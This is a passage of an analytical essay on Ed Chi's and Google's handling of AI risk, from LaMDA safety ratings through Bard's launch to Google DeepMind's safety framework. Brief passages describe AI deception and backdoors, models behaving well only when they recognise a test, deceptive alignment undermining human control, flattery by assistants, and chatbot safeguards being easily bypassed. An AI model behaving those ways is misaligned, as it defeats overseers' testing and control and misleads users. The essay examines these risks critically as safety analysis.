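Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They wrote their rules for American society and say that no single set of rules and training data can satisfy conflicting cultural norms. Their score also merges every kind of violation and ignores severity, so a mild profanity and instructions for an assault can each count as one unsafe answer. They propose involving affected communities in collecting and labelling data. A year later Croak (2023), then a Google vice president and also one of LaMDA's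 authors, reported in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* that Google had worked on rater disagreement and rater diversity for generative models.

### An earlier test of paid raters

Fourteen years earlier, Chi had studied a more basic problem with paid judgements, which was whether the people giving them were paying attention. *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) used Amazon's online market for small tasks, where anyone could offer a few cents for a few minutes' work. The LaMDA paper does not cite this study, and there is no evidence that it influenced the LaMDA procedure.

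In the first experiment, workers earned five cents for rating a Wikipedia article on a seven-point scale and suggesting improvements. The researchers compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. Nearly half of the comments were useless, and many workers finished faster than they could have read the article. Eight workers were responsible for 73% of the suspect responses.

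For the second experiment, the researchers changed the task so that workers had to count an article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before rating it. The researchers could check these answers, and faking them convincingly took about as much effort as doing the work.

| | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 58 | 124 |
| Ratings of 14 articles | 210 | 277 |
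| Invalid comments | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 (p = 0.07) | 0.66 (p = 0.01) |

The fall in careless work is convincing, but the closer match with the administrators is less convincing because each correlation is based on only 14 articles, and a difference of this size could easily be chance.

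The lesson applies more easily to LaMDA's factual ratings than to its safety ratings. A developer can check whether a rater searched for a claim and found a source, but has no similar way to check a rater's judgment that a joke demeans somebody. Kittur and colleagues noted that bad responses are hard to spot when people are giving opinions. Good task design can get raters to read carefully, but it can't determine whose sense of offence should count.

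### Effects that no single answer shows

Even perfect raters would see only one answer at a time. In *From Human-Centered to Social-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Cooper and colleagues argue that AI developers focus on harm to individual users, neglect effects on groups and institutions, and wrongly assume that protecting each user protects society. They cite the LaMDA paper as one example of this focus, though their main subject is ChatGPT.

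Wang and colleagues discuss the case of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT falsely stated that Hood had gone to prison over a bribery scandal, when he had in fact exposed it. A test of factual accuracy would count this as one wrong answer, but Wang and colleagues also consider the legal consequences, such as whether a chatbot's developer is liable for defamation. In education, they ask which students are most likely to benefit from ChatGPT and which are more likely to be caught cheating.

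Although the criticism is partly unfair to LaMDA, whose rules cover hatred against groups and claims about elections, its central point holds. If a thousand pupils each ask a chatbot for an essay, every essay may pass the safety test while their school loses its usual way of finding out what they know.

Thoppilan and colleagues concede much of this. They give the example of a model that rarely refers to women as chief executives, a biased pattern even if no single answer breaks a rule. They say that researchers should consider the social setting in which people will use a model. They also say that their method misses slow effects, such as users' growing dependence on a chatbot, and they report no study of these effects for LaMDA. Chi had raised a related difficulty about recommenders in his 2021 seminar abstract, writing that a loss function could hardly capture their long-term objectives.

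Testing single answers is still useful because it can find a dangerous reply before release. Effects on schools or courts, however, may become visible only once many people use a system, and Wang and colleagues want developers to track those effects over time as well.

### How Google tests Gemini

Google has since replaced LaMDA with its Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the latest, Gemini 4 Carbon, in November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. In a report on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the main areas that its content policies cover. Google tests its models against these policies with large-scale evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

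The published scores no longer depend directly on a panel of raters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier model, gives content-safety results only from automated evaluations and presents them as increases or decreases in performance, so readers can see whether the model improved but not how often it fails. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, a subject the LaMDA team left for later.

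## Chatbots and assistants since 2023: the risks Chi names, compared with warnings of catastrophe

In August 2023 Chi gave a keynote, "The Large Language Model Revolution", at KDD, a large conference on data mining. He spent most of it on what the models could do and apparently left the risks to the end. ChatTube's *Exploring the Revolution of Language Models*, a machine-made summary of the video, lists the risks in the last of its seven parts, after the first hour, as responsibility, safety, fairness, privacy, factuality, AI-generated content, personalisation and over-memorisation.

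None of that wording is Chi's. The summary is some evidence of which subjects he raised, but not of how worried he was about any of them, and the software may have left some subjects out.

### Risks and remedies in the keynote

Factual errors have the clearest remedy. A model can look up sources and show which ones support its answer, as LaMDA did. Developers can update the sources without retraining the model. LaMDA could still cite a web page for a wrong sum, so grounding makes errors easier to catch but doesn't eliminate them.

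Over-memorisation means a model stores passages of its training text word for word and may repeat them, along with personal details such as phone numbers. Personalisation makes this harder to avoid, because an assistant needs private details to be useful to its owner and must not reveal them to anyone else. "AI-generated content" could mean several things, such as readers mistaking machine text for human work or new models learning from the output of old ones.

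An audience member's notes on the same talk, in *Reflections from KDD 2023* (2023), mention none of these risks and mostly cover ways to get better answers. The notes describe evaluating a model's outputs as critical, as it had been with recommender systems. They also cover self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

Self-consistency helps only with some errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model picks the right one 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority of five attempts will then be right about 84% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, so voting makes a wrong answer look more certain.

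Chi also sat on a panel about the opportunities and challenges of language models for universities, industry and society, according to *kdd2023 notes*, another attendee's record. The notes give only the panel's title and speakers, so they don't show whether it discussed larger dangers, which would have fit the topic.

### Five difficulties with Bard

*Google Bard 官方大解密*, from the Taipei press event that year, attributes to Chi a more detailed list of five especially hard problems in developing generative AI, and describes what Google was doing about most of them.

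| Difficulty | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model gets complex or factual subjects wrong | Teach it to use Google Search and cite sources |
| Bias | Answers reflect prejudice or one viewpoint in the training data | None reported |
| Persona | Users think the model has opinions or feelings | Study how to remove such answers from the training data |
| False positives and negatives | The model refuses suitable requests or answers unsuitable ones | Adjust the restrictions |
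| Adversarial prompts | Users try to trick the model | Use experience from Google Search and keep testing |

The journalist reports no remedy for bias from Chi, which is surprising because he had co-authored several papers on fairness. He may have discussed a remedy that the journalist left out.

The fourth difficulty is the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. Suppose users send 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes. A stricter filter would catch some of the remaining five harmful requests but annoy more users.

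Google's overview of Bard, which James Manyika wrote in 2023, lists the same five risks in almost the same words, so Chi was probably presenting the company's list. He presumably agreed with it, but the choice of these five risks and the omission of larger ones are better evidence of Google's message than of his own priorities.

His answers to questions are better evidence. Bard displayed a warning that human reviewers might read users' conversations, and a reporter asked Chi why. He replied that the reviews showed how capable the model was and that Google used people's ratings to choose examples for further training. He said Google kept no personal characteristics and used the material only as experimental data. That addresses what Google kept, but a reviewer could still read private details a user had typed.

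The article also mentions an idea from Google's technical staff that a language model might act as a scientist and even help develop Bard. The journalist joked that Bard could then grow by itself. Google presented the idea as a way to improve the product. A year later, in its policy on severe risks, Google DeepMind treated the ability to speed up AI research as a capability to watch for.

### The launch of Bard

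Chi was Bard's Research Platform Lead, so the launch shows how a team he helped to lead dealt with known faults. In a demonstration Google published in February 2023, Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The Museum of Failure notes in its entry on Bard that the European Southern Observatory had taken the first such pictures. It says that Google's shares fell by 7–8%, wiping out more than $100 billion of market value in a day.

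Grounding should catch this kind of error, because a search would have turned up the earlier pictures. The error also shows the limits of asking users to check answers, since a parent who has to ask is unlikely to recognize a wrong one.

Critics inside and outside Google said the announcement was premature, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ruined... Why Did They Announce It?* Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search, told a German newspaper that Google felt urgency but also "a greater sense of responsibility". Samar Fatima, a researcher at RMIT University in Australia, called the announcement a rushed, knee-jerk response to ChatGPT.

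Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google's own reviewers had raised a more serious objection. They had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm, but the head of their team had overruled them. She told Bloomberg she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. It is not publicly known whether Chi took part in that decision.

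Google began giving selected users access to Bard on 21 March. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then found, in *Misinformation on Bard, Google's new AI chat*, that the chatbot produced persuasive misinformation on 78 of 100 false narratives. The campaign group was looking for failures, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary users received false information, but it shows that Bard's safeguards were easy to get past.

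Google kept calling Bard an experiment, and so did Chi's biography. In TechRadar's *Google Bard content should be fact-checked, recommends current Google VP*, Debbie Weinstein of Google UK recommends Bard for developing ideas and advises people to check its facts with Google Search. At the Taipei event, Google said it had released an unfinished product because the developers needed to learn which uses mattered most to people, such as translation, summaries or help with primary-school mathematics.

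That is a reasonable argument for a small trial. It becomes weaker as the number of users grows, because errors affect more people, many of whom will ignore the label. Google later gave users a better way to check Bard's answers. Google's *การอัปเดตล่าสุดของ Bard*, a Thai-language post, describes a button that makes Bard search the web for pages on the claims in its answer. Users can then click highlighted passages to see evidence for or against those claims. Google extended the feature to more than 40 languages, but it helps only people who think to press the button.

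### From chatbots to personal assistants

Chi's later talks focused more on personalized assistants. In the abstract for *The LLM Revolution*, a talk for a September 2023 conference in Taiwan, Chi (2023) said he would cover chatbots, tool use and reasoning. He praised models for writing text nearly indistinguishable from a person's, making jokes and, eventually, adapting to each user's preferences. He named no risks in the abstract, although text that passes for human writing is also useful to fraudsters.

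Two years later, in his abstract for Academia Sinica, Chi described a "universal personal assistance" built on three trends, and again named no risks. The trends are a single model that can reason and handle text, images, video and sound; research on "personalization and user alignment"; and the combination of System 1 and System 2, psychologists' terms for quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

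The best clue to what he meant by "user alignment" is a workshop on personalised AI where he had used the same abstract in April 2025. In *The 3rd Workshop on Personal Intelligence with Generative AI* (The Web Conference, 2025), the organisers ask for research on privacy, reliability and adapting models to users' preferences and needs, including "preference alignment". This supports reading "user alignment" as fitting an assistant to its user, but the organisers wrote that description, and Chi doesn't define the term.

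Alignment of that kind can conflict with safety. An assistant perfectly aligned with its user would help a fraudster write better scam messages. Refusing would make it less aligned with that user but safer for everyone else.

Close personalization can also harm the user, as it can with recommenders. An assistant that learns which answers please someone may learn to flatter them. Chi doesn't discuss this risk in his abstracts.

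Google has described more modest problems. When it launched its Personal Intelligence feature in Malaysia, Google (2026) warned of "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated subjects, and asked users to mark such answers with a thumbs down. The company also said that Gemini looks up personal data, such as a user's booking, to answer questions about it. Google says it trains the model on prompts and responses only after filtering or obscuring personal data, so that the model learns how to find a booking without learning its details. This deals with memorisation, but users still have to trust Google with the booking.

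### Risks that might emerge with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) looks further ahead than any of these talks. Jason Wei, then at Google, wrote it with 15 co-authors, including Chi, who is listed eleventh. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

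Wei and his co-authors warn that risks could appear in the same way. Their evidence on existing harms is mixed. Larger models did better on one test of gender bias in occupations, but on another, bias grew with model size when the question was ambiguous. Larger models also memorised more of their training data, though developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicate passages.

The authors then discuss dangers that might exist only in future models, such as hidden "backdoors" that trigger bad behaviour, unintended deception and the production of harmful content. The possible responses they list are filtering the training data, forecasting, governance and automated searches for harmful behaviour.

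So Chi shares authorship of the claim that testing current models may not reveal what future models will do. But the passage is short, and none of its examples is necessarily catastrophic. Readers also can't tell who proposed the claim.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford disputed part of the underlying argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a model must get all five digits of a sum right, an increase in its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% raises its chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 59%, so steady progress looks like a leap. If dangerous abilities also grow steadily, developers could anticipate them with better measurements, but they would have to know what to measure.

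### Warnings from Google DeepMind's leaders

In May 2023, three months before Chi's keynote, more than 350 people signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023). The one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, called for the world to give this risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis signed it. Whether Chi did is unconfirmed, but not signing would reveal little about his views, since the great majority of AI researchers didn't sign.

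Hassabis had been giving such warnings before ChatGPT appeared. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls a November 2022 interview in which Hassabis advised against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some of his peers to experimenters who don't realise their material is dangerous. Google announced Bard about three months later. Hassabis was then running DeepMind, which was still separate from Google Brain, where Chi worked.

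His main theme since then has been competition. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He said rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, which was becoming more difficult. In June 2026, as McDowell (2026) reports, he told a Stanford audience that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. He called for regulation quick enough to keep up, and said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

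Hassabis made these remarks as the laboratory's chief executive, before he became its chair in August 2026. In the messages announcing the change, Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that it was critical to get the next steps right, and Pichai told them that Google had to accelerate its work.

Google DeepMind has also turned some of these concerns into procedures. Its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One such capability would be giving serious help to someone planning a biological attack. The company periodically tests whether its models are approaching a level. If one is, the company is supposed to protect the model's parameters against theft and limit what users can do with it.

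The first version covered biology, cyberattacks, AI research and systems that act autonomously. In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, the danger that a system deliberately undermines human control. It added harmful manipulation that September.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Rohin Shah and 29 colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains the reasoning in more detail. Chi is not among the authors. They divide the ways AI could cause severe harm into four groups:

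- **Misuse**, when a person uses the system to do harm.
- **Misalignment**, when the system knowingly does harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes**, when the system does harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks**, when harm arises from the interaction of many people and systems and no single one is to blame.

Most of the difficulties on the Bard list are mistakes, while adversarial prompts belong mainly under misuse. Shah and his colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and largely set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with them. They propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI to help people judge answers too hard to check alone. The second is to monitor and restrict the model as if the training had failed.

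### Which risks should come first?

Concentrating on errors in current products lets developers measure their progress by counting false answers before and after they change the model. The work also builds testing skills that a laboratory will need for more dangerous systems. Bard's early failures suggest that these skills were still scarce in 2023, and a company that can't stop a chatbot from repeating known falsehoods has little reason to be confident that it can control a far more capable system.

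Shah and his colleagues reply that watching for harm and then fixing it is acceptable only if the first failure is tolerable. Google could correct a false claim about a telescope the next day, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. The method also works only if failures are visible. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test would get reassuring scores even if it behaved badly in real use.

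This is a good reason to start on severe risks early, because safeguards may take years to develop. But nobody can check the work against a record of past catastrophes, so much depends on the developers' judgement. Google DeepMind chooses its own danger levels and designs many of the tests, while competing in the race that Hassabis warns about. Outside rules would help, but a research manager can't supply them.

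A manager in Chi's position can decide what an assistant is allowed to do. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank account can act on a misread request, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. A thief who tricked the assistant could exploit the same access, as could a system pursuing its own goals. Asking for confirmation before a payment, limiting the assistant's permissions and logging its actions would reduce all three risks.
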